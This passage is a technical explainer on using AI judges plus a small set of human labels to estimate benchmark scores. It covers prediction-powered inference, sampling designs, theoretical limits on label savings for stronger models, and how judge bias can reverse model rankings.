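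These plans depend on a guess at ρ², usually from a small pilot study. Kim warns that overestimating ρ² leads to too few human labels. If ρ² in Kim's example were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 labels and 2,000 verdicts would give the same precision as 126 human labels alone, instead of 200. The final interval would still be valid but wider than planned.

Such errors are likely because small pilots measure ρ² poorly. By the usual approximation for correlations, a pilot with 30 labels that finds a ρ² of 0.385 is compatible with true values from about 0.11 to 0.64, which give multipliers from 1.1 to 2.8. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low ρ² or trying a range of values.

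### The cheapest mix of judging and labelling

If one human label costs c_h and one judged answer costs c_j, the total cost is c_h·m + c_j·N. For a fixed budget, the best mix is the one where an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it buys labels or verdicts. An extra label reduces the variance in proportion to (1 − ρ²)/m², and an extra verdict in proportion to ρ²/N². Dividing each by its cost and setting the results equal gives

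N/m = √(ρ²c_h / ((1 − ρ²)c_j)).

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for the share of answers that people should label. The rule matches this ratio when the evaluator first rescales the judge's scores to predict the human labels as well as possible.

Suppose a human label costs $1, a judged answer costs 1 cent, and the budget is $250. For the running example, the ratio of judged answers to human labels is √(0.626 × 100) ≈ 7.9, so the evaluator should buy about 231 labels and 1,830 judged answers. The standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 points if the evaluator spends the whole budget on 250 human labels. Matching the 2.6 points without a judge would cost about $350.

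Those prices aren't far from real ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29, about a tenth of what the human labels cost. A set of model labels the same size as the human set cost $4, so each human label was roughly 70 times as expensive. Specialist labels can cost much more, but the best ratio grows only with the square root of the human price, so a hundredfold rise in that price raises the ratio tenfold.

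The exact ratio of judged answers to human labels also matters little. In the $250 example, doubling or halving it raises the standard error by less than 2%. With a better judge, whose error rates are both 5%, the ratio rises to about 20, but the evaluator should still buy 208 human labels. The standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.7.

A judge can also be too expensive to use at all. Comparing the best mix with spending everything on human labels shows that the judge is worth paying for only if

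ρ² > 4k/(1 + k)², where k = c_j/c_h.

If a judged answer costs a hundredth as much as a human label, ρ² needs to exceed only 0.04, so almost any judge is worth using. If it costs a tenth as much, ρ² has to exceed 0.33, which could rule out a judge that runs long searches or executes code for every answer, unless it is considerably more accurate than a cheap one. The cost of a judged answer should include producing the answer, which for some agent benchmarks is more expensive than judging it.

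### Why PPI++ can fail with very few labels

All these calculations treat the best weight λ as known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues described the weighting as "essentially never worse" than using the human labels alone, which holds in large samples. In small samples, the estimate of λ may be so far off that the weighting makes the score less precise.

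For yes-or-no verdicts, the weight is the share of accepted answers that people mark correct minus the same share for rejected answers. If a judge rejects 5% of a strong model's answers and people label 20 answers at random, the sample has a 36% chance of containing no rejected answers, which leaves the weight undefined, and a 38% chance of containing exactly one. With one rejected answer and 90% of the accepted answers marked correct, the weight is 0.9 if the rejected answer is marked wrong and −0.1 if it is marked correct.

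Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found this problem when estimating how often language models refuse requests. They had more than 50,000 prompts and answers, with human labels for whether each answer was a refusal. For each number of labels, they made 350 draws, each with a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers. PPI++ beat using the human labels alone on the data as a whole, but it cut the average error by about 30% for some of the tested models and increased it by up to 20% for others.

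In one pair of models that Eyre and Madras compared, the automatic verdicts varied half as much for the model where PPI++ failed as for the one where it succeeded. Low variation makes the weight unstable because its formula divides by the variance of the verdicts. They therefore add a positive constant to that variance, a technique called *ridge regression*, which pulls the weight towards zero. They choose the constant by testing different values on held-out parts of the labelled data. Where PPI++ had done 20% worse than the human labels alone, the ridge version did about 10% better. Fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line worked equally well. Both fixes helped most at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became indistinguishable from PPI++.

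If the scores and labels follow a normal distribution and N is unlimited, standard regression theory implies that estimating the weight from m labels multiplies the variance by (m − 2)/(m − 3). PPI++ is then more precise than the labels alone only if ρ² exceeds 1/(m − 2), which is 0.08 for 15 labels and 0.04 for 30. Having few labels can hurt precision much more when the verdicts are yes-or-no, as the example with one rejected answer shows.

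*No Free Lunch* (2025), which studies this trade-off, found that PPI++ intervals tend to be too narrow when the evaluator uses the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate. The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*, which splits the labels into parts and sets the weight for each part using the labels in the other parts.

Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or condition. The software also shrinks the weight when there are too few labels to estimate it well. Having 30 labels makes the method reasonably safe, but in the running example it would still give a 95% interval of about ±14 points, even with unlimited judged answers.

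More elaborate corrections need more labels. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) predicted human outcomes from a model's prediction and many other variables, with labels for 10% of each group. With the largest set of input variables, the estimates from two of the fitting methods had on average 5% and 12% more variance than those from the labelled data alone. A weighted combination of several methods avoided this increase.

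### Choosing which answers to label

In the examples so far, people labelled a simple random sample of answers. By chance, such a sample may contain too many answers that the judge accepted, as the calibration set above did. PPI++ corrects for this afterwards. An evaluator who has the judge's verdicts before labelling starts can prevent it with *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the answers into groups, or strata, and sampling separately from each.

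In the running example, people would label 132 accepted answers and 68 rejected ones, chosen at random within each group. The estimate is 0.66 times the share of correct answers in the first group plus 0.34 times the share in the second. With unlimited judged answers, it has exactly the same variance as PPI++ at the best weight, but doesn't require estimating a weight. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way, with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, and adding further corrections only if they are worthwhile.

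Stratifying helps more when the judge is reliable on some answers and unreliable on others. Suppose that half the questions in the running example are easy to judge, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95. The other half are hard, with 0.82 and 0.45. The true score is 0.60 in both halves, so the judge's overall error rates are unchanged. With 200 labels and unlimited judged answers:

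| Method | Labels on easy half | Labels on hard half | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ with one weight | about 100 | about 100 | 2.7 points |
| Separate weight for each half | 100 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| Separate weights, more labels where the judge is worse | 55 | 145 | 2.3 points |

The last row uses *Neyman allocation*, a rule from survey statistics. It gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of what the judge can't predict, which here is 0.18 for the easy half and 0.47 for the hard half. The 200 labels then give about the same precision as 460 labels without a judge, compared with 325 when the evaluator ignores the difference between the halves. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) uses the same principle to divide labels among survey questions, and also accounts for each question's importance and cost.

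The savings are smaller when the groups differ less. Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and aims for the precision that 200 human labels alone would give. The best plan uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second. Kim compares this total of 94 with a plan that needs 195, but that plan puts most of its labels where the judge is reliable. Labelling the same share of both groups would take about 101. In the cases Kim examined, the saving over equal shares was at most 12.9%, and it was barely 2% when the ρ² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

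The ideal allocation of human labels across groups depends on how much the labels vary within each group, which nobody knows before labelling (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) use the judge's stated confidence in place of this unknown variation. Misleading confidence makes the allocation less efficient and the interval wider, but the interval remains valid in large samples.

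Fisch and colleagues stratified answers into ten groups by the judge's score. On Seahorse, a set of human-rated summaries, PPI++ gave intervals about 10% narrower than those from the human labels alone, and stratifying increased the reduction to as much as 20%. On AttributedQA, where an answer counts as correct only if the cited document supports it, stratifying increased the reduction from 20% to as much as 30%.

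They also report that estimates from 300 labels on Seahorse were as precise as estimates from about 600. That seems optimistic, since it would require an interval 29% narrower. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024), the best stratified method made intervals on Seahorse 19% narrower with 300 labels, equivalent to having about 460. The judge helped more on AttributedQA, where 200 labels were equivalent to about 400 for one of the two systems tested.

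Stratification also works less well when labels are scarce. Hofer and colleagues found that stratifying into five groups did worse than plain PPI with fewer than roughly 100 to 150 labels, or 20 to 30 per group.

Hofer and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability distribution describes the uncertainty about each unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no judge, the unknowns are the share of answers it accepts and the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are correct. They draw 10,000 plausible values for each unknown, combine them into 10,000 estimates of the true score, and report the range that contains the middle 95%. For plain PPI, this range is almost the same as the interval from the standard formula, but the Bayesian method is more flexible. For example, if the judge sometimes answers "unknown", the evaluator can treat those answers as a third group without deriving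 a new formula.

#### Active sampling

*Active sampling* goes further and gives each answer its own chance of receiving a human label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues show that this chance should be proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on answers of that kind, and that people should always label the most doubtful answers. To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator divides each observed error by the answer's chance of selection. If people label an answer that had a 10% chance, the judge's error on it counts ten times, to make up for similar answers that nobody checked.

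Active sampling was tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 points, it needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have required. The expensive grader was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person, and the cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts.

On AttributedQA, where people had provided the labels, combining a cheap judge with randomly chosen human labels still gave better estimates than using the human labels alone, but active sampling was little better than random choice. The judge's uncertainty estimates varied too little to show where it was likely to be wrong. A hypothetical version of active sampling that used the judge's actual errors often did much better, so active sampling could help much more if judges' uncertainty estimates predicted their errors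 more accurately.

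## Why does a judge save so little labelling when it grades stronger models?

New models are the ones evaluators most want to measure, and they are also the ones for which a judge tends to save the fewest human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on the saving in 2024. If r is the judge's agreement rate with the human raters, then

0.5 ≤ r ≤ θ implies ρ² ≤ 0.5.

A ρ² of 0.5 corresponds to a label multiplier of 2, so when the condition holds, a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, no matter how many answers it grades.

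The condition r ≤ θ means that the judge misgrades at least as many answers as the model got wrong. Requiring r ≥ 0.5 excludes judges that are wrong more often than right. In the running example, the judge's agreement rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ. At a true score of 0.60, the agreement rate is 0.82, which is higher than the true score, so the theorem doesn't apply. It applies at true scores of 0.875 and above. For a model with a true score of 0.90, this judge's multiplier is only 1.3.

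### Where the factor of two comes from

Suppose that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. The value of its verdicts depends on which mistakes it makes:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right | ρ² | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrongful acceptances | 90 of 100 | none rejected | no information | 1.0 |
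| Five of each kind | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| All wrongful rejections | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

In the last row, every accepted answer is right, so human labels on those 80 answers would add nothing. But half of the 20 rejected answers are right too, so correctness varies among them, with a variance of 0.25. Since they make up 20% of all answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, down from 0.09. Dividing 0.09 by 0.05 gives the multiplier of 1.8.

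The same reasoning works for any judge that meets the condition. Take all the answers that received the same verdict, and let a be the share of them that are right. The variance within this group is a(1 − a). The larger of a and 1 − a is at least one half, so the variance is at least half the smaller one. That smaller share is the error rate of the best single guess for the whole group. Averaging over the groups shows that the variance the verdicts leave unexplained is at least half the error rate of the best guesser who sees only those verdicts.

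Such a guesser can follow the judge, reverse the judge, call everything right or call everything wrong. Under the theorem's conditions, none of these has a lower error rate than calling everything right, which is wrong for a share 1 − θ of the answers. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2, and

multiplier ≤ θ(1 − θ) / ((1 − θ)/2) = 2θ.

The ceiling is slightly below a factor of two. It is 1.9 for a model with a true score of 0.95 and 1.6 for one with a true score of 0.80.

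Dorner and colleagues derive the factor of two with a longer argument. They write ρ² as a function of the agreement rate, the specificity and the gap between the agreement rate and the true score, then use calculus to check every point where ρ² could be highest. The maximum lies where the judge rejects every wrong answer and both the agreement rate and the true score approach 100%.

The multiplier can be far below two if the judge and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge grades by answering the question itself and checking whether the model's answer matches. If the model gets every question right that the judge does, and some others, then the judge shares all of the model's wrong answers. It therefore accepts every wrong answer and rejects only correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the multiplier then can't exceed 1.125. With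 a judge that is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, the multiplier is only 1.01.

### Could a better correction help?

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can get a more precise estimate than PPI++ from the same yes-or-no verdicts. Their proof uses the *Cramér–Rao bound*, a standard result that limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given how much information the data contain. The ceiling on ρ² therefore limits how much labelling any unbiased correction can save with such verdicts.

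The data depend on three unknowns: the true score, the sensitivity and the specificity. An answer with both a verdict and a human label falls into one of four cells, as in the tables above, while an answer with only a verdict falls into one of two. For each kind of answer, the proof calculates how sharply the probabilities of these outcomes change with the three unknowns. It adds up this information over all the answers and inverts the resulting three-by-three matrix. The matrix entry for the true score is the lowest possible variance:

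θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)].

This equals the variance of PPI++ at its best weight. The proof relies on a computer algebra system because the algebra is long.

The result strictly covers only unbiased estimates, and PPI++ has a small bias when the evaluator estimates its weight from the same labels. The efficiency theory that Chen and colleagues use covers this case because it doesn't require exact unbiasedness, and it gives the same minimum in large samples.

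Both proofs assume that people label a random sample of the answers, and that the estimate uses only the verdicts and labels, without information about individual questions or outside knowledge of the judge's error rates. An evaluator who drops one of these assumptions may do better than the theorem allows. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* adds limits on the error rates. Kim uses a prediction model that can be wrong without biasing the result, because the evaluator knows each answer's chance of receiving a human label.

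Stratified sampling can also get around this limit, because a judge that is weaker than the model overall may still be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the multiplier was below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, six subjects had a multiplier above two with Claude as the judge, and one did with Llama.

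### The experiments on tests with known answers

Dorner and colleagues ran their main MMLU experiment on models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. They replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers, so a model's answer counted as correct if the judge had chosen the same option. They then used the correlation between these verdicts and the real key to calculate the highest multiplier possible with unlimited judged answers.

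The multiplier was below two, and often well below, except when flagship models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it was always below two, even when the strongest model in that experiment, Palmyra-X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

These judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, answered 84% and 79% of the MMLU questions correctly. Their agreement rates could be even higher than these scores because MMLU has four options per question. If the judge and the model choose different wrong answers, the judge still correctly rejects the model's answer.

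Part of the explanation is a relationship between ρ² and Youden's J that Dorner and colleagues also proved. For any useful judge,

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J.

In the experiments, the multipliers were much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. The factor 4θ(1 − θ) is 0.96 at a true score of 0.60, but falls to 0.36 at 0.90 and 0.19 at 0.95. So even if a judge's J stays the same, it can lose most of its usefulness as models improve.

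#### Using the judge's probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure the judge was. In another MMLU experiment, Dorner and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to whichever of the four options the evaluated model had chosen. These *soft scores* consistently raised the multiplier, but it remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge.

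The theorem has a version for soft scores, which the evaluator first recalibrates so that a fraction a of the answers with score a are right. The *soft agreement* is the average probability that the judge's score gives to the human verdict, and the disagreement is one minus the soft agreement. For answers with score a, the average disagreement is 2a(1 − a), which is twice the variance that the score leaves unexplained. If the soft agreement is no higher than the true score θ, the disagreement is at least 1 − θ, so the unexplained variance is at least (1 − θ)/2. This is the same lower bound as before, so the multiplier again can't exceed two.

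Soft scores help because they separate the judge's doubtful verdicts from its confident ones. They can't push the labelling savings past the ceiling unless the extra detail also raises the judge's soft agreement above the model's true score.

### When people's preferences are the truth

The theorem is less useful for pairwise comparisons, where θ is a win rate. In an even contest θ is 0.5, so any judge that does better than chance agrees with people more often than the model wins, and the theorem's condition fails. The theorem then puts no upper limit on the multiplier, which can still be low. In an even contest, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must agree with people more than about 85% of the time to reach a multiplier of two, the same threshold that makes the Rogan–Gladen correction worthwhile.

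On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues found that with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier was below two for all six models in the benchmark's published results, though it was close to two for some. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, also used GPT-4 on MT-Bench and measured an average ρ² of 0.119, which gives a much lower multiplier of 1.14.

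The two papers treat the votes differently, which probably explains much of this gap. Dorner and colleagues took the majority vote of the experts, dropped ties and pooled each model's contests against its five rivals. Zhou and colleagues counted a tie as half a win and calculated ρ² separately for each pair of models. Pooling makes the outcomes easier to predict, because some rivals are much weaker than others and the judge can detect the mismatch. An evaluator who wants the win rate between two particular models should expect savings closer to the lower figure.

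Zhou and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4's average ρ² was 0.122 over the 121 pairs of models with more than 100 votes. The best judge they tested, a small model trained on human votes about other models, reached 0.248, a multiplier of 1.33. To check that ρ² predicts the real saving, they repeatedly resampled the votes and compared the error of the corrected estimate with the error from human votes alone. The corrected estimate reached the same error with fewer votes, and the fraction of votes saved matched ρ² almost perfectly.

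Newer judges don't seem to predict human preferences much better than older ones did. On Arena votes, ρ² was below one half for GPT-5.2 in Chen and colleagues' test and for Claude Opus 4.6 in Lee and colleagues' test. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' best judge agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 had. Part of the reason may be that voters disagree with one another, which limits ρ² for any judge.

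The saving was also modest in a related task, judging search results. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of 60,000 queries, and people labelled the results of 30. The correction lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, a multiplier of 1.6. Judging only 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision.

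### Judges that make fewer mistakes than the model

Dorner and colleagues also extend the theorem to judges that are better than the model. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε between 0 and 1, the multiplier can't exceed 2/ε. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can't exceed 4.

This limit is generous for yes-or-no verdicts. The best case is still a judge whose mistakes are all wrongful rejections, and its multiplier works out at θ(1 + 1/ε). For a model with a true score of 0.90:

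| Judge's mistakes as a share of the model's (ε) | Limit 2/ε | Best case | Judge with equal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

The multiplier therefore depends on how many mistakes the judge makes compared with the model. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, the judge must also make half as many to keep roughly the same multiplier.

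#### Grading with a reference answer

If grading is easier than answering, a judge can make fewer mistakes than a model that is better at the task. The simplest way to make grading easier is to show the judge a reference answer. One example is *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents remember what they have done, using questions about logs of an agent's actions. The logs average about 57,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

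Qwen3-32B is the judge, although it answered only 52% of the benchmark's questions correctly when Zhao and colleagues tested it, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2. As the judge, it receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and only has to decide whether the two answers match. It doesn't need to find anything in the log, which was often too long for it to read in full when it answered the questions itself.

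To check the judge, people labelled 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, 50 from each of the benchmark's six areas. At least two people labelled each answer, with a third settling disagreements where necessary:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans mark correct | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Humans mark incorrect | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Total | 197 | 103 | 300 |

The agreement rate is 278/300, or 92.67%. Sensitivity is 190/205 = 0.927 and specificity is 88/95 = 0.926, so J is 0.85. The squared correlation is

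ρ² = (190 × 88 − 7 × 15)² / (205 × 95 × 197 × 103) ≈ 0.70,

which gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 3.3 with unlimited judged answers. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 22 disagreements, and a multiplier anywhere from about 2.5 to 5 would be consistent with them.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the judge agrees with people on 93% of the answers, while the model's true score in the sample is only 68%. The judge made 22 mistakes and the model made 95, so ε, the ratio of the two, is 0.23. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible multiplier at that ratio is 3.6, and the actual multiplier is close to it at 3.3. The theorem depends on how well the judge grades, and the judge's own score on the test can be a poor guide to that.

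The advantage would shrink as models improve. If the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its multiplier would be 2.7 for a model with a true score of 0.80, 2.0 at 0.90 and 1.5 at 0.95. Above a true score of about 0.93, the judge would again make more mistakes than the model, so its multiplier could not exceed two.

The reference answers also took human work. Graduate-level annotators wrote 12 questions and answers for each log in the main part of the benchmark, 2,496 in all. These can be reused for every later model, whereas labels for a model's own answers are useful only for that model. The people who checked the judge also saw the reference answers, so the 93% agreement can't be used to check whether those answers are right. If a reference answer is wrong, the judge and the human raters are likely to make the same mistake, and no correction based on the raters' labels would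 remove it. Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single reference answer.

### How many labels a strong model needs

A low multiplier matters less when the evaluator needs few labels anyway. The variance θ(1 − θ) is 0.24 at a true score of 0.60 but only 0.0475 at 0.95. For a 95% interval of ±3 points, an evaluator without a judge needs about 1,020 labels for the weaker model and only about 200 for the stronger one. A judge that meets the theorem's condition could reduce the 200 to about 107 at best.

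Leading models often differ by less than three points, so telling them apart requires a narrow interval. At a true score of 0.95, an interval of ±1 point takes about 1,800 human labels without a judge and at least 960 with the best judge the theorem allows.

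## What happens when judged scores are used to compare models?

Benchmark readers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. A biased judge can still rank two models correctly, because errors that affect both may cancel in the difference between their scores. Whether they cancel depends on how similar the judge's error rates are for the two models.

### When the judge errs equally on both models

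If sensitivity and specificity are the same for models A and B, both judged scores lie on the line p = Jθ + (1 − q0). Subtracting one score from the other removes the constant:

p_B − p_A = J(θ_B − θ_A).

The judge in the running example gives 0.66 to a model with a true score of 0.60 and 0.69 to a model with a true score of 0.65. The better model's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the judge still ranks the two models correctly, as any judge with a positive J does.

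A smaller gap takes more data to detect. When the models answer different questions and have similar true scores, the number of answers needed is proportional to the variance of a single verdict divided by the square of the gap. That is θ(1 − θ)/(θ_B − θ_A)² with human labels and p(1 − p)/(J²(θ_B − θ_A)²) with the judge. The judge therefore needs more answers by a factor of

p(1 − p) / (J²θ(1 − θ)) = 1/ρ²,

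or about 2.6 in the running example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point lead at the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator would need about 1,470 human-graded answers from each model, or 3,820 judged ones. The judged answers would usually still be much cheaper.

Most benchmarks give every model the same questions. This pairing makes comparisons more precise because a hard question tends to lower both models' scores. If the human labels for the two models have a correlation of c across questions, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference in scores by 1 − c. Noise in the judge's verdicts weakens this effect. If the judge's errors on the two answers are independent, its verdicts have a correlation of only cρ², and pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − cρ². With c = 0.5, pairing halves the number of human-graded questions needed, to about 730, but cuts the number of judged questions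 needed by only 19%, to about 3,080. Grading with the judge then takes 4.2 times as many questions as grading with people. Pairing helps more if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both models' answers to a question.

### When the error rates differ

Now suppose that the better model's mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 for that model and 0.7 for the other. The better model's judged score is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.655, just below the weaker model's 0.66. The 10-point difference in specificity reverses the order of the two models despite the better model's 5-point lead in accuracy, and more questions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong order.

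An evaluator can cause such a difference by grading the models with different judges. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven vision-language models graded one another's conversations. The average score a judge gave ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, and the average score a model received ranged from 0.33 to 0.63, so changing the judge moved a score about as much as changing the model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that estimates and subtracts each judge's leniency, warns that rescoring one model with a new judge adds the whole difference in leniency between the two judges to the comparison.

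Using the same judge throughout removes that problem, but different judges may still rank the models differently. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to score nine models on 178 scientific requests from real users. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first.

#### A complete reversal

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can even reverse a ranking completely. This happens when a judge grades two-option questions by its own answers, and every model gets right all the questions that the judge does, plus some others. As explained above, such a judge accepts all of a model's wrong answers, a share 1 − θ. If it is right on a share a of the questions, it also accepts the model's answers to those, so the judged score is

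p = a + (1 − θ).

If a better model's additional right answers are all on questions the judge gets wrong, each one can lower its judged score. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, models with true scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 can get judged scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, respectively.

Real models don't overlap this neatly, although Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers come close. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

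The judge in the reversal example has an agreement rate, r, of 80% for every model. By Dorner and colleagues' limit of 2(1 − r), only a lead of more than 40 points would guarantee that two models are ranked correctly. Even with the AMA-Bench judge, which agreed with people on 93% of answers, the lead would have to be about 15 points.

### Shared and separate calibration

An evaluator can use human labels to correct the comparison in two ways. In *shared calibration*, people label one model's answers, and the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on those answers and uses them to correct every model's score. In *separate calibration*, people label some of each model's answers.

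Shared calibration is very efficient if the error rates really are equal. The two Rogan–Gladen estimates then have the same constant and divisor, so the estimated gap is simply

(p̂_B − p̂_A) / Ĵ.

An error in the estimated specificity affects the estimated gap between two models only through Ĵ. For example, suppose the models have true scores of 0.60 and 0.70, and the running example's judge grades 10,000 answers from each. With 200 labels on the weaker model's answers, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points. PPI++ with 200 labels for each model uses twice as many labels and has a standard error of about 3.8 points.

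But dividing by a positive Ĵ can't change the sign of the judged gap, so shared calibration never corrects a wrong order. It magnifies the error instead. In the example where the better model's mistakes were easier to spot, the judged gap is −0.5 points, and shared calibration turns it into −0.8 when the truth is +5. Fiedler derives the bias for a model A whose error rates differ from the shared ones:

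[θ_A(q1_A − q1) − (1 − θ_A)(q0_A − q0)] / J.

The J in the denominator makes a mismatch most damaging when the judge is weak.

#### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated a comparison in which model B is 5 points better than model A. The judge's sensitivity equals its specificity for each model, but J can differ between the models.

In one set of simulations, the judge's J was always 0.05 higher for model B than for model A. Confidence intervals based on shared calibration missed the true gap between the models too often even when J was moderate, and missed it more often as J fell. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each model separately removed much of the systematic error but gave very noisy estimates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model had close to 95% coverage throughout.

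In the other set, J was fixed at 0.3 for A and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for B. When J was 0.3 for both, the error rates were equal and the uncorrected gap was too small, as predicted by the shrinkage formula, which gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. The bias from shared calibration grew with the difference in J. Once the difference reached 0.3, the corrected gap was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ again changed little.

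#### The MMLU-Pro study

The real comparison was between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models for which J differed so much on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

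| Subject | Judge | True gap | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |
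| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges gave Qwen a much higher score. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's, while accepting similar shares of their wrong answers (61% and 65%). This made Gemma 3's raw score 7 points too low and Qwen's 11 points too high. Perhaps Gemma 3 reached correct answers with reasoning that the judges found incomplete.

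Shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one. It divided the wrong gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 and got −33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so an evaluator would have been wrongly confident that Qwen was better. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided this error, but their interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful.

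PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma 3 above Qwen but overestimated the gap. Fiedler attributes the difficulty to poor judge quality, but the labelled calibration questions were also unrepresentative. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of these 239 questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ started from the larger lead, and such weak judges could do little to correct it. Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed the true gap, but all four used labels from the same 239 questions, so the misses are not three independent failures.

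The maths results were milder. The models were almost tied, but the uncorrected gap and the gap estimated with shared calibration both put Qwen ahead, and all four 95% intervals from these two methods excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a gap within about a point of zero, and its intervals included the true gap.

Two of the uncorrected gaps in the table are almost exactly right, but only because the judge happened to misrate both models by nearly the same amount. Mistral Large overrated both models in law, and Gemma 4 underrated both in engineering.

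#### Can an evaluator check whether sharing is safe?

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. Shared calibration isn't justified if the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did in biology. Shared calibration may still fail, as it did in maths, when the interval includes zero.

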